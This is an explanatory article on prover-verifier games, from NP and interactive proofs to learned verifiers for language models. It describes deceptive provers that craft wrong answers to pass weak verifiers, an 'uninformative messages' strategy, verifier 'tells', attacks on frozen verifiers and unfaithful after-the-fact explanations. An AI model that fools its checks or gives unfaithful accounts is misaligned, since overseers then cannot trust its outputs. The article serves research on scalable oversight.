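# Prover–verifier games and training AI models to give checkable answers

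## Provers, verifiers and what makes an answer checkable

A prover–verifier game is a way of training AI models in which one model, the prover, produces answers with supporting work, and a weaker party, the verifier, decides whether to accept them. The verifier earns reward for judging correctly, and the prover earns reward when the verifier accepts its answers. Researchers study these games because AI systems now produce work, such as long mathematical proofs and large programs, that the people who asked for it cannot easily check. If training can get a capable model to give answers that a weaker judge can reliably sort into right and wrong, people can use those answers without having to trust the model.

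A capable but untrusted prover is paired with a weak but trusted verifier, which can be a short computer program, a small neural network or a person with a few minutes to spare. This arrangement comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they take, and it relies on the fact that checking an answer sometimes takes far less work than finding it.

### Hard to find, easy to check

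The direct way to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 is to try dividing it by each prime in order. The first 23 primes, up to 83, all fail, and the twenty-fourth, 89, divides it to give 97. Anyone who receives the answer "89 × 97" can confirm it with a single multiplication. The same check rejects a wrong answer that looks about right, such as "83 × 104", which equals 8,632. The result of the check doesn't depend on who sent the numbers or what argument came with them.

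The gap between factoring a number and checking the factors widens quickly as the number grows. In 2020 a French and American team split a 250-digit number into two 125-digit primes, which took 2,700 years of processor-core time according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). A laptop can multiply the two primes back together in far less than a second. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, factored a 260-digit number with about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, using heavily optimised software for a known algorithm, as reported in Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). RSA, an encryption system that protects much internet traffic, commonly uses numbers of about 617 digits. No known method can practically factor those on conventional computers, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

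Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. In late November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast method, though no laboratory had shown one publicly by the end of the month. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose blog comment set off much of the talk, struck the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026). A fast method would be very bad for RSA, but checking a factorisation would still take only one multiplication.

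### Completeness and soundness

Two properties make the multiplication check trustworthy. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, define them for yes-or-no questions:

- **Completeness:** some prover exists that can always convince the verifier of "yes" when the correct answer is "yes".
- **Soundness:** no prover exists that can trick the verifier into "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

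Completeness requires only one good prover, while soundness must hold against every possible prover, including one designed to deceive. Neither property is useful alone, since a verifier can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything.

The factoring check has both properties for the question "does this number have smaller factors?" If the number is 8,633, a prover can send 89 and the verifier will accept. If the number is 8,641, which is prime, every candidate factor leaves a remainder, so no prover can make the verifier accept.

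Problems of this shape make up the class NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, writes the condition for a problem $L$ as

$$w \in L \iff \exists y\,\big(|y| \le |w|^k \text{ and } R(w,y)\big)$$

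where $w$ is the question, $y$ is the certificate, $k$ is a constant and $R$ is a relation that a computer can check in polynomial time. For factors, $R(a,b)$ holds when $b$ lies strictly between 1 and $a$ and divides $a$. Reading the formula from left to right gives completeness (a true "yes" has a certificate) and from right to left gives soundness (a certificate exists only for a true "yes").

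NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an older and equivalent definition, not for "not polynomial". It also includes many problems outside arithmetic. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives the example of a university housing officer who must pick 100 of 400 students for a dormitory without including any pair the dean has listed as incompatible. Checking a proposed selection is easy, but finding a valid one seems hopeless.

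NP includes every problem that a computer can solve quickly, because the verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Whether NP contains anything more is the P versus NP question. Most complexity theorists believe that it does, but the question was still open in late November 2026, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). One reason for caution is that fast methods can take a long time to find. As Cook notes, mathematicians long wondered whether a computer could quickly tell that a number has smaller factors, and it turned out that it can. No fast method for finding the factors is publicly known.

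### Proof by question and answer

An NP certificate can only support a "yes" answer, and some true statements seem to have no short certificate. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. A prover can show that such a route exists by sending it, but there is no known short proof, in general, that a network has no such route.

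In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) widened the idea of proof to include interactive proofs, in which the verifier can ask questions and toss coins. They compared NP proofs to those that can be "written down in a book" and interactive proofs to those that can be "explained in class".

Consider remainders after division by 7. The squares of 1 to 6 leave remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so 1, 2 and 4 count as squares, and 3, 5 and 6 do not. Suppose that a prover claims "3 is not a square". The verifier checks the claim like this:

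1. It secretly picks a random number $r$ from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin.
2. On heads it sends the remainder of $r^2$. On tails it sends the remainder of $3r^2$.
3. The prover must say which way the coin fell.

With $r = 2$, the message is 4 on heads and 5 on tails. Because 3 is a non-square, the message is a square exactly when the coin lands heads, so a prover that can recognise squares always answers correctly. If the prover falsely claims that 2 is not a square, the verifier sends $r^2$ or $2r^2$, both of which are squares. The message is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4 whichever way the coin lands, so it carries no information about the coin and the prover can only guess. The prover passes one round with probability one half and twenty rounds in a row with probability below one in a million.

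The verifier could have worked everything out alone for 7, but it has no efficient way to do so for a number hundreds of digits long whose factors it does not know. The coin test works just as well for such a number.

Interactive proofs don't give certainty, because the verifier may accept a false claim with a tiny probability. Repeating the protocol can make that probability as small as desired. In the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) point out that the verifier has to trust only its own coin tosses. It need not trust the prover or even know the prover's program.

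### Rates in place of guarantees

In an interactive proof, a mathematical argument puts a small bound on the error. No such argument is available when the verifier is a neural network or a person, so completeness and soundness have to be measured. Completeness becomes the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and soundness is measured by the share of incorrect answers it accepts, which should be close to zero.

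Suppose a verifier accepts 92% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones. How much to trust an accepted answer then depends on how often the prover is right. If the prover is right 90% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 900 correct ones, of which the verifier accepts 828, and 100 incorrect ones, of which it accepts 7. Fewer than 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the prover is right only 10% of the time, the same verifier accepts 92 correct answers and 63 incorrect ones out of 1,000, and about 41% of the accepted answers are wrong.

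The second rate also depends on where the incorrect answers come from. A verifier might reject nearly all of a model's ordinary mistakes and still accept most of the wrong answers that a model has learned to write to get past it. The exact definition of soundness covers every prover, but no experiment can try them all. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, therefore use a weaker soundness condition that covers only provers of the same model family as the helpful one, reasoning that a user needs protection from the kind of system that is actually giving the answers. In their experiments they relax it further, to a low rate of false acceptance against attacks of limited strength. Their completeness condition is stricter than the classical one in one respect, because the helpful prover must itself produce correct answers that the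 verifier accepts.

From here on, "checkable" means roughly that some verifier accepts nearly all the correct outputs and rejects nearly all the incorrect ones, including those a prover has optimised to pass.

### How training brings in the verifier

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. For a factoring problem, a one-line program could give a reward of 1 if the proposed factors multiply to the right number and 0 otherwise.

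Ground truth is the known correct answer to a training problem. Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school math problems with published answers, so a program could check each solution's final answer. There is no ground truth for the questions people most want help with, which are those nobody has answered yet.

A learned verifier is a model trained on many solutions labeled "correct" or "incorrect". It scores how likely a new solution is to be correct, usually from 0 to 1. It needs ground truth during its own training but not when someone uses it. The score can also be part of a prover's reward, but this can cause problems because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score. A clearer solution raises it, and so may a wrong solution of a kind that the verifier misjudges.

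### Legible, explained, faithful

Legibility is how easily and accurately a reader, usually a person, can judge whether an output is correct. It differs from an explanation of how the model reached its answer and from a faithful record of the model's reasoning, though people often confuse it with both. For example, if a model answers that 8,633 = 89 × 97, a reader can check this by multiplying, even though the answer doesn't show how the model found the factors.

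Suppose a model is asked to factor 8,633 and answers "89 × 97". The answer is legible because a reader can confirm it with a pencil, but it does not show how the model found it. Suppose the model also explains that 8,633 is 16 less than 93 squared, so it equals (93 − 4) × (93 + 4). This is a valid way to find the factors, but the model may not have used it. It may have seen the factorisation during training, or tried primes one after another, and written the explanation afterwards. The explanation would then be unfaithful, meaning that it does not match the process that produced the answer. The answer would still be correct and just as easy to check.

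A faithful explanation can also be unreadable, or it can describe a wrong answer. A complete log of every operation inside the neural network would be perfectly faithful, but no person could read it. A model could also give a plain, truthful account of how it guessed 83 × 104 because the product looked close, and the answer would still be wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues draw the same line between legibility and explainability. Legibility concerns whether a reader can verify the solution, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it", and a model's output can have one property without the other. They argue that in high-stakes settings correctness matters more than understanding. That is reasonable when people will use only the answer, but less reassuring if they worry about what the model is trying to do, since a model could have almost any reason for producing an answer that passes every check.

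An "explanation" can also mean an account of why a result is true. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes a 166-page proof by an OpenAI model about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. Mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found it very hard to learn anything from it.

Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the AI model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), the proof is code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and Alpöge said that he did not yet fully understand it himself. Lean cannot confirm that the statement at the top of the file really is the Riemann hypothesis,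 so people still had to check that. When the article appeared, nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported doing so. Whether an answer is checkable depends on the verifier, and a proof that a program can check is not necessarily legible to a person.

### From interactive proofs to language models

Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently set out the P versus NP problem in 1971. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff added interaction and randomness to proof checking in 1985, and László Babai independently devised the closely related Arthur–Merlin game, in which Merlin, the powerful prover, sees all the coin tosses of Arthur, the verifier.

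In 1992 six computer scientists proved that a verifier can check a proof by reading only a small part of it. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, repeat a comparison from *Quanta* magazine: a million diners run up a bill, which can be rewritten so that a few spot checks are enough to test the total. Engineers have since built systems on this theory, in which an untrusted remote computer returns a result along with a proof that takes much less computation to check than repeating the original work. As of that 2022 survey, the systems could handle only fairly small computations, mainly because producing the proof required so much computation from the prover.

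In all of this work, a person designs the verifier and proves that it is sound, which requires an exact statement of what counts as correct. Many questions that people ask AI models have no such statement. In their 2021 game, Anil and colleagues let neural networks learn the roles of both prover and verifier, and tested this on two small algorithmic tasks. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models that solve grade-school math problems. They found that training a prover against small verifier models also made its solutions easier for people to judge under time pressure.

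## When the check can be written as a program

Training a model to give checkable answers starts with choosing a checker. The easiest case is a rule that can be written as a program, such as multiplying two numbers to confirm that they are factors of a third. A person can prove that such a rule is sound before training begins, and the proof holds however training changes the prover. Training then only has to teach the model to give answers and support that the rule accepts.

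### Models that prove each answer

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call a model of this kind "self-proving" in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The model receives a question $x$ and gives an answer $y$. A hand-written verifier $V$ then sends the model a fixed number of queries, reads the replies, and accepts or rejects. In the simplest case, $V$ sends no queries and reads a single message supporting the answer.

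The definition has two parts. The first concerns only $V$, which must be complete with an honest prover and sound against every prover. A wrong answer may get through with probability at most $s$, the soundness error. The second part concerns the model. Its verifiability is

$$\mathrm{ver}(P)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim P(x)}\big[V\text{ accepts }y\text{ after querying }P\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that the questions come from. A model is $\beta$-self-proving if this probability is at least $\beta$.

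Soundness holds against every prover, even one that has read $V$'s code and has unlimited computing power, because the proof of soundness does not depend on the model. Verifiability can only hold on average, because a neural network that learns from samples will not match the honest prover on every question.

This split is useful to someone who wants the answer to one particular question. If a model scores 96% on a benchmark, the user can't tell whether its answer to that question is among the 4% that are wrong. If the model is 0.96-self-proving and $s$ is zero, the user can run $V$, and any answer it accepts is certainly right. When the questions no longer resemble those drawn from $\mu$, the model may fail to prove most of its answers, but $V$ still rejects the wrong ones.

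Verifiability also implies accuracy. Wrong answers can contribute at most $s$ to the acceptance rate, so a $\beta$-self-proving model answers correctly at least $\beta - s$ of the time. The reverse doesn't hold, since a model can give correct answers without being able to prove them.

### Certifying a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The prover supports this answer with two more whole numbers, called Bézout coefficients, which here are 1 and −1. The verifier makes two checks:

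1. The coefficients must combine the inputs into the answer: $1\times 212 + (-1)\times 159 = 53$.
2. The answer must divide both inputs: $212 = 4\times 53$ and $159 = 3\times 53$.

The second check shows that 53 is a common divisor. The first shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides every sum of their multiples, including 53.

If the prover claims 106, it can pass the first check, since $2\times 212 - 2\times 159 = 106$, but it fails the second because 106 does not divide 159. If it claims 1, it passes the second check because 1 divides both numbers, but it fails the first whatever coefficients it sends, because every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. No false claim passes both checks, so the soundness error is zero.

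The whole check takes two multiplications, one addition and two divisions with remainder. Finding the coefficients takes a little longer, but the extended Euclidean algorithm, a method of repeated division, does it quickly, so nobody needs a neural network for it. The task tests whether a model can learn to prove its answers at all.

### Two ways to train against a fixed rule

The first method, Transcript Learning, collects records of interactions that the verifier accepted and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. For the greatest common divisor, the Euclidean algorithm can generate these records. Where proofs are hard to find, one can sometimes work backwards from the solution. Amit and colleagues give the example of proving that a large number $p$ is prime using the factors of $p-1$, which are generally hard to find from $p$ alone. One can choose the factors first, multiply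 them, add one, and keep the results that are prime. They warn that the model may learn patterns specific to how the examples were constructed instead of a skill that carries over to other questions.

They also prove that Transcript Learning reaches any target level of verifiability if the training objective has a single smooth peak (is concave), which is generally false for neural networks. Their bound on the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of tokens the prover sends, so doubling the length of the proofs quadruples the bound. By this bound, shorter proofs take fewer examples to learn, and they also take less computation to check.

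The second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, needs no records. The model answers a question, the verifier program queries it, and training makes everything the model wrote more likely if the verifier accepted. After a rejection, nothing changes. On average this moves the model in the direction that raises its verifiability fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{ver}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Acc}\cdot\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a_t)\Big]$$

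Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathrm{Acc}$ is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise, and $p_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. The verifier is a program that takes little compute, so training can run it millions of times, which would be impossible with human raters. But it returns only a single bit at the end, which doesn't show where a proof went wrong. A model whose proofs never pass would learn nothing from this feedback, so training starts with Transcript Learning and continues with reinforcement learning.

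A small transformer with 6.3 million parameters was trained from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, then tested on 1,000 new pairs. An answer counts as proved only if the verifier accepts the coefficients that come with it.

| Training | Correct answers | Proved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement | 98.9% | 78.3% |
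| Transcript Learning with worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The reinforcement result is less certain than the table suggests. Elsewhere the paper reports a gain from 40% to 79.3%, and a caption puts the starting model at 48%. The improvement is large in every version, but the single reinforcement run was slow, taking a month and four days on one graphics processor.

Adding the first few steps of the Euclidean algorithm to the training records helped more and took far less computation. For 46 and 39, these steps give the remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1, with running coefficients that end at $-11\times 46 + 13\times 39 = 1$. The model writes the steps before its proof, and a simple filter removes them, so the verifier reads only the two coefficients. Models trained this way also proved their answers for some pairs that needed more steps than any training record contained, so they weren't just copying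 out the algorithm.

After plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers although only 1.2% were wrong, so nearly all the rejected answers were right but badly supported. A sound verifier accepts only correct answers, but it may reject a correct answer because the prover is poor at writing proofs.

The experiment is small, and each new task would need its own model and its own verifier. Amit and colleagues count reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large language models, as an implementation of their second method. Much of that work scores answers by comparing them with known correct ones, whereas the Bézout check also works on pairs of numbers that nobody has tried.

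### Checking a trained model with little data

A hand-written check can also cover a claim about a whole trained model. Suppose a client pays a company to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two groups. Cryptographic methods can confirm that the company ran the computation it promised, but not that the classifier works well, because the company may have run that computation on skewed data.

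The client can measure the error rate with a modest random sample of labelled cases. Suppose it comes to 15%. As Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, observe, that figure could be superb or very poor, depending on what other classifiers of the same type could achieve. They therefore define a good classifier $h$ by comparison with the best in its class $\mathcal{H}$:

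$$L(h)\le \min_{f\in\mathcal{H}}L(f)+\varepsilon$$

where $L$ is the share of cases that a classifier gets wrong and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. (If no single classifier is best, the minimum becomes the lowest error rate that the class can approach.) In what they call PAC verification, after the "probably approximately correct" model of learning, a verifier with its own random sample questions an untrusted prover. With high probability it must end up with a good classifier if the prover is honest, and it must not accept a bad one from any prover.

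If the client already knows that some classifier in the class makes no errors, checking a proposed classifier is easy. The client draws a sample and accepts if the classifier gets nearly all of it right. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, a standard inequality shows that about 60,000 labelled cases are enough for 90% confidence, however complicated the class is. Finding the classifier takes at least on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ cases, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. With $d$ at one million, that is on the order of 20 million cases.

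Usually nobody knows how well the best classifier does, so the prover has to supply evidence that nothing in the class does much better than the one it proposes. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with thresholds, the simplest class. Suppose a rule flags patients as ill when a blood reading is 50 or more. It gets 16% of people wrong, with 8% ill but below 50 and 8% healthy but at 50 or above. A higher cut-off still misses the ill people below 50, and a lower one still flags the healthy people at 50 or above, so every cut-off has an error rate of at least 8%. The proposed rule's error rate is therefore at most twice that of the best cut-off. To check this, the verifier only has to estimate the two 8% figures.

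Goldwasser and colleagues prove that checking takes far fewer samples than learning for one richer class built out of thresholds, even when the prover sends only one message. For another, the prover must choose particular inputs and obtain their labels, while the verifier needs only random cases. They also construct a class where checking takes as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

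Mutreja and Shafer (2022) showed in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that, for any hypothesis class of VC dimension $d$, a verifier needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ random samples, while learning needs a number proportional to $d$. If $d$ is one million, verifying instead of learning can reduce the part of the sample count that depends on $d$ from a million to no less than a thousand.

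The reason is a version of the birthday problem. The argument uses $d$ equally common inputs and a class that can label them in any way. In one world, every label is a fair coin toss, so no classifier beats 50%. In the other, one label is slightly more likely for each input, so a good classifier can beat 50%, but the verifier doesn't know which label that is. A single label from each input looks like a coin toss in both worlds. The verifier can tell them apart only by seeing the same inputs more than once, because repeated labels agree slightly more often in the second world. Repeats start to appear after about $\sqrt{d}$ draws. The prover cannot make up for missing repeats, because a dishonest prover in the second world can send exactly what an honest one would send in the first.

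Mutreja and Shafer also give a protocol that matches this dependence on $d$ for classifiers that say "yes" on a union of $d$ intervals of the number line. The earlier protocol for that task guaranteed only about twice the best error rate. In the new one, the honest prover's sample grows roughly as $d^2$, so the client needs less data but the company needs more.

Comparing a classifier with the best in its class also fits poorly with everyday machine learning, where popular algorithms have no proof that they come close to the best. Mutreja and Shafer therefore define a second guarantee, that the classifier does about as well as a named algorithm does on average. Researchers are still working out which classes allow savings. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds protocols for further classes of yes-or-no functions, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*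 (2026) shows that PAC verification is closely related to a form of identity testing, which means judging from samples whether an unknown distribution matches a known one.

These protocols cover classes simple enough to analyse exactly, which excludes large neural networks. They also certify only average performance, so a client who accepts the blood-test rule knows how often it errs but not whether it is right about the next patient.

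### Questioning a model checker

Engineers have also built a working tool in which the verifier asks questions. A model checker is a program, unrelated to AI models, that decides whether a design such as a circuit meets its specification in every possible run. In *iSMC*, Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) present a model checker that certifies its answers through an interactive proof. Other certifying model checkers send a single certificate, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

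The prover in iSMC sends a log of the solver's operations, with a claim about the outcome of each comparison. Repeating the operations could take far longer than reading the log, so the verifier turns the logical formulas into polynomials and tests the claims at random points.

For example, the formula "$x$ and $x$" is true for one of the two values of $x$. Written as a polynomial, it is $x\cdot x = x^2$, which equals 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, so adding these two results counts the cases where the formula is true. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the count is 2.

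1. The verifier asks for the polynomial and adds its values at 0 and 1. The honest reply, $x^2$, gives 1 and exposes the lie. The prover has to send something else, such as the constant 1, which gives the required total of 2.
2. The verifier picks a random number $r$ and compares the prover's polynomial at $r$ with $r^2$. The constant 1 equals $r^2$ for only two values of $r$, out of about 2.3 billion billion in the number system that iSMC uses.

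For a large formula, the verifier goes through the operations one at a time, replacing each claim about a compound formula with claims about its parts, until only claims about single variables remain. It can check those itself.

Czerner and colleagues ran iSMC on 53 problems from a 2025 hardware competition, keeping those it could finish within 15 minutes. The chance of accepting a false result never exceeded 2.54 in ten million. The verifier never took more than 3.6 seconds and was on average 33.4 times faster than the prover. Solving and proving together took about twice as long as solving alone. The choice of solver added more time than proving did, since iSMC's solver was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that gives no certificates.

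The prover must choose its polynomial before it learns $r$. Otherwise it could pick one that passes both steps. To save memory, Czerner and colleagues also built a version that works through the log in the opposite order, and so reveals the random numbers early. That version is sound only if the prover keeps no memory between questions. They consider that assumption reasonable for a prover that may be faulty but isn't malicious, for example one whose code is public. It would be a poor assumption about an AI model suspected of trying to deceive.

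### Where hand-written rules run out

Adi Shamir proved that in an interactive proof, a fast verifier that can ask questions and toss coins can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But completeness only guarantees that an honest prover exists, and that prover may need an impractical amount of computation.

The need for an exact standard of correctness is a harder limit. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a person who questions a language model about one claim, and their guarantees cover only claims with a definite truth value. Each application must also supply its own bound on how often a check passes a false claim. One of their examples is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If exactly one of 200 requirements is violated and the organiser checks one at random,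 the chance of finding the violation is 1 in 200. To have a 95% chance, the organiser must check 190 of them, which is hardly better than checking them all. The polynomials in iSMC avoid this problem because a single false claim makes two polynomials differ almost everywhere, but nobody has a comparable encoding for an argument in ordinary English.

If the argument is translated for a proof assistant such as Lean, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original claim, as with the Riemann hypothesis. People also make mistakes when they do the checking themselves. Someone who does each check correctly 99% of the time completes 60 checks without a mistake only about 55% of the time. In the protocol Zhang and colleagues propose, one failed check is enough to reject a true claim.

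Most of what people ask language models falls outside these limits. No one can write a program that decides whether a summary is fair, or whether each step of a maths solution written in prose follows from the one before. Researchers can instead train the verifier on examples, but this gives up the proof of soundness. Anil and colleagues accept this, and hope for a protocol that, "if not mathematically sound", at least lets prover and verifier together reach more reliable answers than the verifier could alone.

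## When the verifier must be learned: setting up the game

A hand-written rule exists before training starts, but a learned verifier has to find its rule during training, while the prover is changing too. The two networks can settle into a useful arrangement, in which the prover sends real evidence and the verifier checks it, or a useless one, in which the verifier ignores every message. The outcome depends on the rewards and on which network commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues analyzed the possible orders for a simple game and found that most of them inherently allow bad outcomes.

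### Two loss functions

The game is about yes-or-no questions. The prover sees a question $x$ and sends one message $z$. The verifier reads both and gives a probability to each answer. It can't reply, so the exchange has the shape of an NP proof, with $z$ as the certificate. Training adjusts each network to lower its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_v=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_v(y\mid x,z)\big]\qquad \mathcal{L}_p=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_v(1\mid x,z)\big]$$

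Here $y$ is the correct answer, 1 stands for "yes", and $p_v$ is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer. The verifier's loss is low when it puts high probability on the correct answer. The prover's loss is low when the verifier puts high probability on "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct. The prover's loss is about 0.11 if the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gives "yes" a probability of 10%.

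The two losses are identical when the correct answer is "yes", so the networks cooperate. When the answer is "no", the prover can gain only if the verifier loses. A single prover that always argues for "yes" therefore trains the verifier on both good evidence and deception. Anil and colleagues measure completeness by the verifier's recall, the share of true "yes" cases it accepts, and soundness by its precision, the share of accepted cases that are "yes".

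### Eight orders of play

The losses alone don't determine where training ends up. That also requires a definition of a stable outcome, and Anil and colleagues consider two. In a Nash equilibrium, neither network can lower its own loss by changing its strategy while the other stays put. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one network leads, and it chooses its strategy knowing that the other will reply as well as it can. If the verifier leads, with weights $w_v$ against the prover's weights $w_p$, the condition is

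$$w_v^*=\arg\min_{w_v}\mathcal{L}_v\big(w_v,\,w_p^*(w_v)\big),\qquad w_p^*(w_v)=\arg\min_{w_p}\mathcal{L}_p(w_v,w_p)$$

where $w_p^*(w_v)$ is the prover's best reply to the verifier's choice.

A strategy here is a full set of network weights, which determines how the network behaves on any question. So it also matters whether each player chooses its weights before or after the question and its answer are revealed. The prover and verifier can choose at the same time or in either order, and the question can be revealed before both choices, after both or, if they choose in turn, between them. This gives eight games.

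| Order of events | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both together, question | Yes | No | Verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | Prover sends uninformative messages |
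| Question, both together | No | No | Verifier already knows the answer |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | Verifier already knows the answer |
| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | Verifier already knows the answer |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | Verifier already knows the answer |

In the last four games, the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the question and the correct answer. If the question is whether 8,633 has smaller factors, the verifier can choose to always say yes, which is correct for 8,633 and gives it zero loss without reading the message. The same strategy fails on 8,641, which is prime. Anil and colleagues call this the trivial verifier.

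If the prover commits first and the question comes last, the prover does best by sending uninformative messages. Take a game in which half the answers are "yes" and the verifier sees only the message. If the prover commits to revealing the answer each time, the verifier learns to give "yes" a probability of, say, 99% or 1%, and the prover's average loss is about 2.3. If the prover sends the same blank message every time, the verifier can do no better than 50%, and the prover's loss is about 0.7.

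The logarithm in the prover's loss causes this failure. In this game, a verifier that replies optimally gives "yes" an average probability of one half, whatever messages the prover sends. The prover can only affect how much the individual probabilities vary around that average. A logarithmic loss penalises a confident "no" far more than it rewards a confident "yes", so the prover does best by keeping them level. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much junk that people can't tell what is true.

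When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, good protocols are equilibria, but so are some bad ones. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover gains nothing by sending good evidence, and if the prover sends noise, the verifier gains nothing by reading it. Neither can do better by changing alone, so the pair can stay stuck. Anil and colleagues call this the coordination problem.

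### Why it works when the verifier commits first

The proof assumes that the verifier has a complete and sound rule $v^*$ available. Suppose the verifier commits to this rule. When the answer to a question is "yes", the prover's best reply is evidence that $v^*$ accepts, which gives the prover zero loss. When the answer is "no", $v^*$ rejects every message, so the prover can't improve by changing what it sends. The verifier's loss is also zero, so it can't improve by changing its rule. The good protocol is therefore an equilibrium.

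The converse is more useful. No equilibrium gives any weight to a rule with a hole, meaning one that accepts some false claim if the right message comes with it. If the verifier gave such a rule any weight, the prover, which moves second and knows the rule, would send that message. The verifier's loss would then be above zero, although it could have had zero by committing to $v^*$. For the same reason, no equilibrium gives weight to a rule that no prover can satisfy on some question whose answer is "yes".

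Having the verifier move first also removes the coordination problem. A verifier that ignores all messages would do better by switching to $v^*$, because the prover would respond by sending the evidence that $v^*$ accepts. When the networks move simultaneously, that response isn't guaranteed.

In some proof games, the prover should commit before the verifier. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover commits first and its opponent, the estimator, replies. The soundness proof needs an estimator that uses not much more computation than the prover. Building one requires playing the prover repeatedly against itself, which is possible only once the prover is fixed.

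### One bit and a blank

Anil and colleagues first studied a task small enough to analyse exactly, which they call the binary erasure channel. The prover sees one bit and tries to make the verifier answer 1. The verifier sees only the token the prover sends. This token must either match the bit or be blank, so a "1" token proves that the bit is 1.

Suppose the prover starts by sending a blank half the time, whichever bit it holds. A blank then gives the verifier no information about the bit. But the verifier almost always accepts the token "1", so training pushes the prover to send it more often when the bit is 1. Once the prover does so nine times out of ten, only one blank in six comes from a 1, and the verifier learns to distrust blanks. This strengthens the prover's incentive to send "1". Eventually the prover always sends "1" when it can, and the verifier accepts nothing else.

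Anil and colleagues prove that standard gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step, reaches this outcome if the verifier learns faster than the prover. They also prove that if the prover leads, and so accounts for the verifier's reaction, the gradients on the same task point the opposite way. The prover then ends up sending only blanks.

### Testing the verifier after training

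A verifier can reach high accuracy in training without learning to check anything. The prover's messages may have a "tell", a feature that gives away its false claims, and a verifier that relies on the tell will fail against a prover without it. So Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifier and attacked it in two ways. They kept training the prover against it, and they optimised each of the prover's messages directly for acceptance. These attacks roughly correspond to the two verifier-first games in the table, where the prover replies before or after it sees the question.

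As a baseline, they trained other prover–verifier pairs cooperatively. The prover in these pairs always argued for the correct answer, so the verifier never received a false claim during training.

The harder of the two tasks used 10-by-10 images with cells of two colours. Each image contained one plus sign, three cells wide, in one colour or the other, and the prover always argued for the same colour. The verifier could look at only a few patches of the image, and it worked out where to look from the prover's message. Because it saw the patches itself, it didn't have to trust the prover about what was in them.

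| Task | Attack on the frozen verifier | Game-trained: recall | Game-trained: precision | Cooperative: recall | Cooperative: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | Further prover training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Erasure channel | Optimised messages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
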